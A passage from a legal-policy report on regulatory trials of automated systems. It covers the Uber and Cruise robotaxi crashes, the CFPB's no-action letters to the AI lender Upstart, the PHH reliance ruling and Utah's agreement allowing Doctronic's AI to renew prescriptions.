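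Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car, a camera system that reported inattention to a supervisor, and a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Pennsylvania had meanwhile written testing guidance, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. The state's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there had obtained one. Officials explained that the permit served as a stamp of approval. Tran worries that such approval could make it harder for a victim to prove that the firm was careless.

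### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber

According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the county prosecutor's office for Tempe passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because the office had once run a public safety campaign with Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, returned the case on 4 March 2019. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driving seat should have seen.

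Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that, with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". The judge imposed three years of supervised probation, and the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed it. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to repay all the victims' economic losses and left the amount open for a year.

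Polk did not explain her decision, so the reasons for the difference have to be inferred from the law and the evidence. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. The case against Vasquez concerned one person's conduct on one evening, which a camera and her phone records had captured. The case against Uber would have involved several decisions by different people over many months, and Uber could offer an engineering or business reason for most of them.

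Arizona's criminal code also makes it harder to convict a company of a felony. Broadly, prosecutors have to show that the company failed to perform a specific legal duty, or that its directors or senior managers committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. Uber had banned phones and fired people for using them, so it is difficult to argue that managers tolerated what Vasquez did. There was also hardly any specific duty for Uber to breach. Arizona did not require a second driver, a safety plan or working emergency braking, but it did forbid drivers to watch a screen and require them to take due care to avoid pedestrians. As well as affecting Uber's incentives, the state's light oversight meant that most of the rules applied to the driver.

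Timing may also have mattered, because Polk wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture, though her office may have seen some of the same evidence. She accepted the case only to decide whether to bring charges, and nothing in her letter prevented another prosecutor from looking at Uber again.

There are reasonable arguments for convicting only Vasquez, the safety driver. She was paid and trained to watch the road, and she would probably have prevented the death if she had done so. Criminal convictions for design decisions that broke no rule might also discourage useful engineering. But Vasquez had the least influence over how the trial was run, and punishing her gives a developer little reason to add a second driver. If criminal law reaches only the safety driver, companies' reasons to take care have to come from lawsuits, regulators and concern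 for their reputation.

### California's conditions for testing

California requires developers to get a permit before testing on public roads. For tests with a safety driver, the NTSB described five main conditions: special training for the driver, constant monitoring of the car, earlier testing in controlled conditions, no fare-paying passengers, and reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies must report crashes and, each year, how often a driver or the software switched off the automated system. Tests without a driver need a separate permit with stricter conditions, including continuous remote monitoring. A third permit, for deployment, allows use by the public. In January 2019, 62 companies could test with a driver, one could test without a driver, and none had a deployment permit.

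A company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own assets, which addresses the judgment-proof problem. It has ten days to report any crash that injures someone or damages property, which makes carelessness easier to detect. Neither requirement applied to Uber's trial in Arizona.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, had moved beyond testing by 2023. It held a deployment permit as well as a permit for driverless tests, and that August the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Cruise was running a commercial service when the crash happened, but it was still under close supervision and only weeks into that expansion.

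On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver might not have avoided the first impact, but the dragging was Cruise's own failure, and it led to a dispute over what the company had told officials. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, that a bad internet connection had sometimes interfered, and that the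 staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The financial penalties came later, and all concerned reporting. The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500 over Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging promptly. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty because the company's first crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise also agreed to submit a plan for better reporting and accept closer federal oversight. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal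 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge if the company met its conditions.

### Whether Cruise paid more for the injury or for its reports

Cruise's three penalties total about $2.1 million, and none of them punished it for dragging a woman along a street. The popular reading that the firm was in more trouble for its reports than for the injury is therefore correct as a description of the fines. NHTSA had no standard for what a driverless car should do after hitting someone, so Cruise broke no such rule. But the agency had ordered companies to report crashes and could easily show that Cruise's reports were incomplete. In Uber's case, officials also found it easiest to punish the breach of a clear duty, which in Tempe belonged to the driver.

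That reading looks weaker once the settlement is included. News outlets reported in 2024 that Cruise had settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, about four to six times the total penalties. The settlement was for the injury, and it was well above the $5 million that California requires a company to be able to pay. Cruise had the backing of General Motors, but a start-up with only the minimum cover might have left her with an unpaid claim.

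The suspension probably cost Cruise more than everything else combined. The DMV cited both an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Disclosure seems to have mattered a great deal, because the DMV left the permits in place for three weeks and acted after it learned about the dragging. But the two grounds are hard to separate. The missing fact was important because it showed a dangerous fault in the software, and a regulator that cannot trust a company's reports has no good way to judge whether its cars are safe.

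Heavy penalties for bad reporting are reasonable because a permit system that relies on the company for most of its information works only if the company loses more by hiding a crash than by admitting it. The criminal fine alone would not achieve this for a company the size of General Motors, but the loss of a permit can. However, officials who punish only the bad reporting may leave the underlying behaviour without a rule, as they largely did in the Cruise case.

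### Later cases

Several of the best-known later cases involve commercial services or customers' own cars instead of test permits. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's service was commercial and its car was stationary, so the death raised little question about Waymo's liability. In January 2026, a commercial Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, when a car with no driver commits a traffic offence, police can send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

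The court decision most relevant to Tempe is an August 2025 verdict by a federal jury in Miami over a 2019 Florida crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a pedestrian, Naibel Benavides. The car belonged to a customer and had a driver-assistance feature; it was not in a trial under a permit. The driver was looking for his dropped phone. The jury assigned him two thirds of the fault and Tesla one third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A civil jury can therefore divide responsibility between an inattentive driver and the company that relied on his attention. Herzberg's family settled before a jury could do that in the Tempe case, and Vasquez was the only defendant in the criminal case.

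## No-action letters in consumer finance: Upstart and the PHH ruling

Arizona asked Uber for nothing and set no conditions on its tests. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces much of American consumer lending law, made an exchange with a company called Upstart. The CFPB promised not to enforce an anti-discrimination law against Upstart's AI lending model, and Upstart supplied data in return. Upstart was already a commercial business, so this was not strictly a live trial, but the CFPB used the arrangement to learn how such models treat borrowers. The public record is also unusually detailed.

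Upstart's platform sets the interest rate and maximum loan for people who apply to its partner banks for personal loans. Its machine-learning model considers education and employment history as well as the usual credit record, which Upstart says helps people with short credit histories. Using this information also creates a legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For about fifty years, regulators read ECOA as also prohibiting disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice turns away more people from one group even though a fairer practice would have met the lender's business needs. A model that learns its own patterns from data can have this effect without anyone intending it.

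### What the CFPB promised Upstart

In September 2017, the CFPB (2017) told Upstart that its staff had "no present intention" of recommending action under ECOA over the model. The letter did not bind the CFPB, and the staff said they did not intend any court or other agency to defer to it. In November 2020, the CFPB (2020) replaced it with a firmer letter and told Upstart that it could reasonably rely on the commitment.

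| | 2017 letter | 2020 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | CFPB staff | The CFPB |
| Laws covered | ECOA and Regulation B, the CFPB's detailed rules under it | ECOA's ban on discrimination, two provisions of Regulation B, and the CFPB's power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, all for discrimination by the model only |
| Planned length | Three years | Three years |
| Early withdrawal | At any time, for any reason | Where necessary or appropriate to serve the policy's purposes, for example if Upstart broke the conditions |
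| Action over past conduct | Possible if Upstart had given wrong facts or broken its commitments | Only if Upstart had not complied in good faith and this had caused consumers substantial injury |

Under the 2017 letter, Upstart reported to the CFPB every quarter on the applications it received, how it chose which to approve and how it limited the risk to consumers. The 2020 conditions were more technical. Upstart had to announce significant changes to the model before making them, provide documentation and performance reports, and give the CFPB access to the software that ran its tests. It also had to check regularly whether the model harmed any group and whether it predicted equally well for each, and compare its approvals with those of other credit models.

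Upstart also had to research less discriminatory versions of the model. The plan is confidential, but the CFPB's published summary includes no requirement that Upstart adopt a fairer version if it found one. Neither letter provided for compensation to borrowers, which the British FCA can make a condition of its sandbox tests. Both letters protected only Upstart, not the banks that made the loans.

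### The results Upstart reported

In August 2019, the CFPB published some of Upstart's results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average yearly cost of the approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. Applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan, and applicants under 25 were 32% more likely.

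Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them. The size of the gains also depends on the traditional model Upstart used for comparison, since a weak one would inflate them. The figures are therefore suggestive at best, although the public would probably not have seen any without the letter.

Upstart also reported no disparities by race, sex or old age that called for further analysis. It had tested whether its model produced larger gaps between groups than the traditional model did, and whether people with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate. A model can pass both tests and still reject far more Black applicants than white ones, because the traditional model may do the same.

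### What the independent monitor found

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Senators wrote to the company, noting that the CFPB, New York's attorney general and a federal bank regulator had all found that judging applicants by data about their schools could sometimes violate ECOA. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then sent Upstart a demand letter.

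The three parties reached an agreement on 1 December 2020, the day after the CFPB issued its second letter. Under the terms published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the law firm Relman Colfax became a neutral monitor and tested the model's compliance with ECOA. Two private groups had pressed a discrimination complaint despite the CFPB's promise.

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor first looked for close proxies, which are variables that help the model mainly because they stand in for a characteristic such as race. It found no evidence of any. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be why they helped the model. The monitor examined variables one at a time, so it could have missed proxies that the model built by combining several of them.

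The monitor then compared approval rates as ratios. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.8. The monitor treated any ratio below 0.9 as a gap large enough to matter, and Upstart's ratio for Black applicants fell below that line. Prices also differed somewhat for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers, but by less than the monitor's threshold. The monitor stressed that an approval gap does not by itself break the law and that such gaps are common in credit models. But a gap does oblige the lender to look for a fairer model that would still meet its business needs.

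The monitor found an alternative model that it considered probably viable. Upstart replaced the model under review before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended using its search method on future versions rather than adopting the alternative. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected one about how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness.

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the current model scores 80 out of 100 for accuracy, and testing suggests that its true score lies between 78 and 82. The monitor would count a fairer model that scores 79 as accurate enough because it falls within that range. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly and reject the fairer one if it were consistently a point worse.

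Upstart argued that small errors matter to the banks and investors that fund it. Its comparison is a reasonable way to detect a real difference between two models, but under disparate impact law the question is whether the fairer model would reasonably serve the business, and a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor found that a fairer model would be practically indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting defaults alone, though Upstart also needs to predict early repayment. The monitor warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because they have already tuned the existing one for accuracy. It also conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

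It is hard to tell whether the CFPB's letters made Upstart less careful. They required more testing than many lenders carry out, and Upstart later wrote that the process had made it a better company. But for part of the period the letters covered, its model grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Upstart had dropped this grouping by the time the monitoring began, and it presented the change to the two advocacy groups in August 2020, six months after the critical report. It adopted the 0.9 threshold and stricter limits on variables related to age because the monitor recommended them. On the public record, private pressure changed the model more than the letters did, although the CFPB may have obtained changes that it kept confidential.

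### How the letter ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), a legal blog, Upstart then applied to shorten the term of its no-action letter to 18 months, so that the letter would expire on 30 May and the company could respond quickly to the market. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it in June.

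The CFPB and Upstart gave different but compatible accounts of how the no-action letter ended. The CFPB (2022) emphasised that Upstart could now change its model without review. Upstart wrote that the agency was moving away from arrangements with individual companies and had approved its request to wind down the letter.

Upstart gave up the protection when waiting for the CFPB to review changes to its model became too burdensome. A firm that can leave will accept conditions only while the protection is worth more to it than the conditions take away, and every delay holds back a lender that keeps retraining its model. After Upstart left, the CFPB could again fully enforce ECOA against it, but the agency had lost its right to see changes in advance just before a large one.

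### How the CFPB's policy changed between 2016 and 2026

The CFPB adopted its first no-action policy in February 2016. It expected to issue no more than three letters a year, each stating only what staff intended. Bankers were unimpressed, and ABA Banking Journal headlined its report *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing 'No-Action' Letter Policy* (2016). The CFPB issued only one letter under the policy, to Upstart.

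The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) replaced its earlier scheme with one in which the agency itself made the commitment. The CFPB also set up a "compliance assistance sandbox", under which it could formally approve a product. It let both policies expire on 30 September 2022. According to the ICBA (2022), a trade association for small banks that had supported both policies, the CFPB said that they had not produced innovation that benefited consumers and had not been transparent enough.

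The CFPB brought both policies back in January 2025 with much tougher conditions, many of them responses to Upstart. In its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the agency complained that Upstart had become a market leader after getting a letter, although other companies had similar models, and that outsiders seemed to have read the letter as an endorsement. Upstart had also sold shares to the public within weeks of the 2020 letter. Under the new policy, the CFPB would never grant a letter to only one firm, and it would invite competitors to apply. Firms could not advertise their letters. Each letter would last two years and lapse automatically if the product changed materially. The public would have 60 days to comment on each application.

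The CFPB offered little evidence that the letter caused Upstart's growth, and studies that link sandboxes to easier fundraising also have difficulty showing causation. The complaint about endorsement is stronger. The CFPB had stated in both letters that it was not approving the model, and people misread them anyway. The same thing had happened with Payactiv, which offers workers early access to their wages. The CFPB gave Payactiv a sandbox approval in December 2020 and later found evidence that the company was presenting it to customers as an endorsement. Payactiv gave up the approval in June 2022 after the CFPB warned of possible termination.

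The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both 2025 policies on 12 May, after four months, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but no replacement policy appears to have followed by late 2026.

Instead, the CFPB relaxed enforcement for everyone. In the same notice, it said it was cutting enforcement back to what statutes require. In spring 2026 it told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising or enforcing fair lending law, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In April it amended Regulation B to state that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, effective 21 July. PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts 'Lighter Touch' Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026) reported in October that lenders were finding it easier to satisfy the agency's examiners.

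An AI lender therefore gets much of the protection that Upstart received in exchange for data and testing, without having to apply. Upstart could lose that protection by breaking the conditions attached to it, but the general retreat of 2025 and 2026 set no conditions for lenders to break. The remaining pressure to test for disparate impact has to come from states, private lawsuits and the possibility that a later administration will change course.

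### When official approval is a defence against private suits

A rejected borrower who suspects discrimination can sue the lender under ECOA without the CFPB's help. The CFPB stated in its 2025 policy that a no-action letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" private plaintiffs or the states. But ECOA's good-faith reliance clause can defeat private claims. Under it, a lender is not liable for anything it did in good faith and in conformity with an official CFPB rule, regulation or interpretation, or with an interpretation or approval from an official whom the CFPB has authorised to give one. The protection remains even if the agency later withdraws the document or a court finds it invalid. The Truth in Lending Act, which governs how lenders disclose the cost of credit, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act contain similar clauses.

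The CFPB based its sandbox approvals on these three clauses. The *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) explained that an approval gave reasons for concluding that a described product complied with a particular law. A firm that kept to the approval's terms in good faith then had a defence under that statute.

ECOA protects companies that act in good faith on an official reading of the law, but an ordinary no-action letter does not give one. In 2017 the CFPB's staff wrote that Upstart's letter was not an interpretation, a waiver or a safe harbour. The 2020 letter gave firmer assurance about enforcement, but the CFPB again declined to say what ECOA meant or how it applied. If a borrower had sued Upstart for disparate impact in 2021, the letter would have been, at most, evidence that the company had taken care.

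In its 2025 sandbox policy, the CFPB confusingly repeated the warning that an approval cannot bind private plaintiffs or the states, a few paragraphs before describing the statutory defence. The most likely explanation is that the CFPB cannot bind a private plaintiff by its own decision, but Congress can, and did so in the three clauses. Even then, the defence covers only claims under the statute in question, not claims under state law.

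The clause may matter more now than it did when the CFPB was issuing letters to single firms. The amended Regulation B is an official rule, so a lender sued for disparate impact could argue that it relied on the rule in good faith, even if a court later struck the rule down. A borrower might answer that the lender had not acted "in conformity with" the rule, because the amendment states what ECOA does not cover but does not prescribe how to lend. No court appears to have settled this. If lenders win the argument, the whole industry will have a protection under a general rule that Upstart did not get from its letters.

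### State attorneys general

When the CFPB withdrew its guidance in May 2025, it pointed out that state attorneys general can enforce the federal statute that created the bureau. They can also enforce their own states' laws, some of which cover disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, which advises lawyers for consumers, names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It expects the CFPB's new reading of ECOA to carry little weight with state courts interpreting their own statutes.

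In July 2025, two months after the CFPB's withdrawal notice, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's AI underwriting model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not properly tested its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

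The allegations resemble the complaints about Upstart, whose model still groups colleges, now by graduates' average income. Upstart adjusts these averages so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group are not collectively marked down. If Massachusetts had objected to Upstart's model in 2021, the CFPB's letter would not have prevented the state from acting.

### When a firm can rely on what officials told it

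The leading Supreme Court case on the exception Price described, for people whom officials wrongly told that their conduct was lawful, is United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp. (1973). The company had discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River, and prosecutors charged it under an 1899 law against dumping refuse in navigable waters. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, had long stated in its regulations that the law covered only waste that obstructed shipping. The Court held that the law also covered the company's waste, but that the company should have had the chance to prove that the Corps had misled it, because the government cannot fairly punish people for following its own wrong account of a criminal law.

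PHH, a mortgage lender, used a similar argument against the CFPB. It referred borrowers to mortgage insurers that bought reinsurance from a company PHH owned. A 1974 federal law forbids kickbacks for referrals in the mortgage business but allows reasonable payment for services actually provided. In 1997 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which then enforced the law, told another lender in a letter that such arrangements were acceptable if the insurers paid no more than the reinsurance was worth.

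The CFPB took over enforcement in 2011 and brought a case against PHH in 2014. An administrative judge recommended that PHH give up about $6.4 million. In 2015 the CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, raised this to $109 million. He read the law as banning any reinsurance payment linked to a referral, whatever the price, and he gave the 1997 letter no weight. The mortgage law's own good-faith clause did not cover informal letters from officials.

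In PHH Corporation v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the penalty. It held that the law did allow payments at a reasonable market price. It also held that, even if Cordray's reading had been correct, he could not apply it to what PHH did while the government was telling the industry that such conduct was lawful. That would deny PHH due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, which includes fair warning of what the law forbids. The judges compared the CFPB to a police officer who tells a pedestrian where to cross the street and then writes a ticket for crossing there.

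The panel had also found the CFPB's structure unconstitutional, and the full court reconsidered the case. In January 2018 it upheld the structure, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional two years later. But it reinstated the panel's rulings on the mortgage law and on PHH's reliance. The CFPB dropped the case that June.

PHH got this protection from a letter the government had sent to another company, but Upstart would have found it harder to get as much protection from its own letters. In the 1997 letter, the government had told the industry what the law allowed, whereas the CFPB told Upstart only what it intended to do and expressly left the legal question open. Upstart therefore had fair warning that its model might break ECOA. Its best argument would have been that the CFPB had told it in 2020 that it could rely on the promise, so the agency could not fairly penalise it for conduct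 during that period. This seems a good argument against the CFPB, but no court has tested it, and the PHH ruling binds only courts in the D.C. Circuit.

The ruling also concerns punishment by the government, so a borrower's claim for damages raises different questions. In 2008, years before the CFPB acted, borrowers brought their own class action in California over PHH's reinsurance.

A developer that wants reliable protection should therefore ask the regulator for an interpretation of the law, preferably in a form that a good-faith clause covers. Regulators have good reasons to refuse. They may not understand a new model well enough to judge it lawful, and a mistaken approval could defeat the claims of people whom the model harms. A no-action letter lets the regulator postpone that judgement but leaves the firm with the remaining risk.

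### Why victims can rarely force an agency to act

A borrower who thinks the CFPB should enforce ECOA against an AI lender has little chance of getting a court to order it. The main obstacle is Heckler v. Chaney (1985), in which death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, arguing that the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued.

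The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that courts should presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether the case is the best use of limited money and staff, and the Court thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess those decisions. It added that an agency that declines to act is not using its power to coerce anyone, so people have less need of a court's protection. The CFPB cited the case in its 2019 policy as part of the legal basis for its letters.

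The presumption does not hold where a statute tells an agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open whether it holds when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. The CFPB's retreat from disparate impact is a general policy, whereas its letters to Upstart concerned one company. But courts have seldom found that an agency has abandoned its duties in this way, and the CFPB can reply that it still pursues intentional discrimination.

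Critics can more easily challenge the amended Regulation B in court, because courts can ordinarily review formally adopted agency rules. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has sued in Washington to have the rule set aside. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB did not respond properly to comments on its proposal, which drew more than 60,000. The main question in the case is whether ECOA covers disparate impact. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the parties will not finish filing their arguments until 12 January 2027, nearly six months after the rule took effect.

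## Utah's agreement with Doctronic on AI prescription renewals

Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure often need a doctor's approval to keep taking a medicine that has worked for years. Doctronic, a start-up with a free AI chatbot that answers health questions, wanted its software to give that approval. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived its own requirements. Utah signed a contract with Doctronic, whereas the CFPB sent Upstart a letter.

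Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can grant a company "regulatory mitigation", or temporary relief from a state rule, only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the state's AI law, the agreement's terms can include restitution to users, time to fix breaches and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

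In December 2024 the Office signed an agreement with ElizaChat, whose app supports teenagers' mental health. The agreement gives the company 30 days to correct the app if it has conversations that require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Later agreements cover dental diagnosis, psychiatric prescriptions, physical therapy and the treatment of mild acne. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

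### What the licensing division promised

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic and the Division of Professional Licensing signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, though its title still includes the word "draft". Schedule A sets out what the Division, which licenses and disciplines Utah's doctors, will not enforce.

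| Who gets relief | What the Division will not enforce | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Rules against unlawful conduct, including unlicensed practice, for AI renewals | Doctronic keeps to the agreement |
| Doctronic | Rules on telehealth (care given remotely) | The AI meets most of the duties of a telehealth provider |
| The physician named as prescriber | Rules against unlawful and unprofessional conduct | The physician only lends a name to the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider |

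Schedule A also contains a plain permission, under which Doctronic "may" use its AI to authorise renewals. That reads like a waiver, whereas the clauses in the table read like a no-action letter, which leaves the conduct unlawful. An injured patient arguing negligence per se from the ban on unlicensed practice would rely on the clauses in the table, and Doctronic would rely on the permission. Even if she won the point, she might gain little, because an unlicensed person can still do the work well and courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat the lack of a licence as proof of carelessness.

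The physician's protection could discourage care, because it would not cover a named prescriber who phoned a patient to check a worrying answer. The Division may have reasoned that a doctor who deals directly with a patient is practising medicine in the ordinary way and should answer for it, but the clause still gives the named prescriber a reason to avoid contact with patients. The Office tells the public that the licensing standards for these professionals "are untouched". That may be true of the standards themselves, but the Division has agreed not to enforce them against a prescriber whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

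Doctronic's own protection depends on its complying with the agreement, but a breach does not end that protection immediately. The Office can first demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement becomes void only if Doctronic cannot produce a plan that satisfies the Office, and the Division can then pursue its normal remedies. The parties did not specify whether those remedies would apply to the period before the agreement became void.

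### Remedies and laws outside the promise

Sections 4 and 6 preserve injured patients' remedies. The agreement does not prevent patients, third parties or any public body in Utah except the Division from taking legal action against Doctronic. For example, the state attorney general could still bring a consumer protection case. The agreement also does not change privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure law.

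Doctronic also has to obtain any federal permission it needs. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that this use of AI meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Utah and Doctronic say that renewing prescriptions is part of practicing medicine, which states regulate. In July the Associated Press reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene, but Utah cannot commit the FDA to that position.

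The agreement did not limit patients' remedies, but Doctronic tried to limit them in its terms of service. In March, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor and member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the terms disclaimed liability for the system. The Office reviewed the terms in May and found that Doctronic claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that users had a doctor–patient relationship with it, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

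In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. The Office now tells the public that its contracts forbid companies to disclaim liability broadly for medical harm. American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of medical negligence, so Doctronic's clauses might have failed anyway. But a patient who read them in the trial's first months could have concluded that suing was pointless. As in Shavell's model, fewer lawsuits would have weakened Doctronic's incentive to take care.

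### What Doctronic owes the state

Every month Doctronic reports how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints it received. Each report must include a random sample of conversations with personal details removed. Doctronic must also tell the Office if it learns of any harm from a renewal. After the agreement ends, Doctronic has 30 days to submit a final report that lists injuries and lawsuits.

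The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection. The Division, whose rules the agreement relaxes, has no such right. The contract contains no fines or restitution for patients, although Utah's law allows both, so its main sanction is the loss of permission. That could be a strong sanction for a company that hopes to expand the service to other states, if Doctronic believes the Office would use it. Allen's worry about regulators' reputations applies here, since the state announced the trial in January 2026 as a "groundbreaking partnership". Doctronic may not mention the contract in its advertising without the Office's approval.

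Doctronic must also hold the Office, the Division and their staff harmless from claims, damages and expenses that arise from its work under the agreement, so if a patient sued the Division and won, Doctronic would have to cover the state's loss. Tran found that Utah's lawmakers had already excluded the state's liability, so the indemnity mainly protects against legal costs and any claim the exclusion doesn't bar.

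The indemnity does not help patients, and if Doctronic ran out of money, the state's claim could compete with theirs for what was left. The indemnity also removes a financial reason for officials to vet the system carefully. But the state says it has no interest in any company's profits, and taxpayers would reasonably object to paying for a private firm's mistakes. If lawmakers want the state to share responsibility for trials it encourages, as Tran proposes, they would have to give patients a claim against the state and drop the indemnity.

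### The three phases of physician review

Before renewing a prescription, Doctronic's software checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes complex cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

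| Phase | Patients covered in the signed agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly and yearly reviews |

The Office has since tightened the requirements for moving from phase one to phase two. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the Office must approve the move. But the signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure and sets no pass marks. The Office's later agreement with the acne company Nolla Health requires the system to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, and two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

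Even a perfect record over 250 prescriptions is weak evidence about rare errors. A system that made a serious error once in every 500 renewals would have about a 60% chance of completing 250 without one. Over 10,000 renewals, it would make about 20 such errors.

It is also unclear how many cases physicians would review in phase two. The signed agreement requires them to review all cases, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10%. At 10%, physicians would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases.

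### The malpractice policy

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, wrote that the policy was said to hold the AI to a doctor's legal standards. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have published the insurer's name, the maximum payout, the exclusions or whether the policy also covers the named physician.

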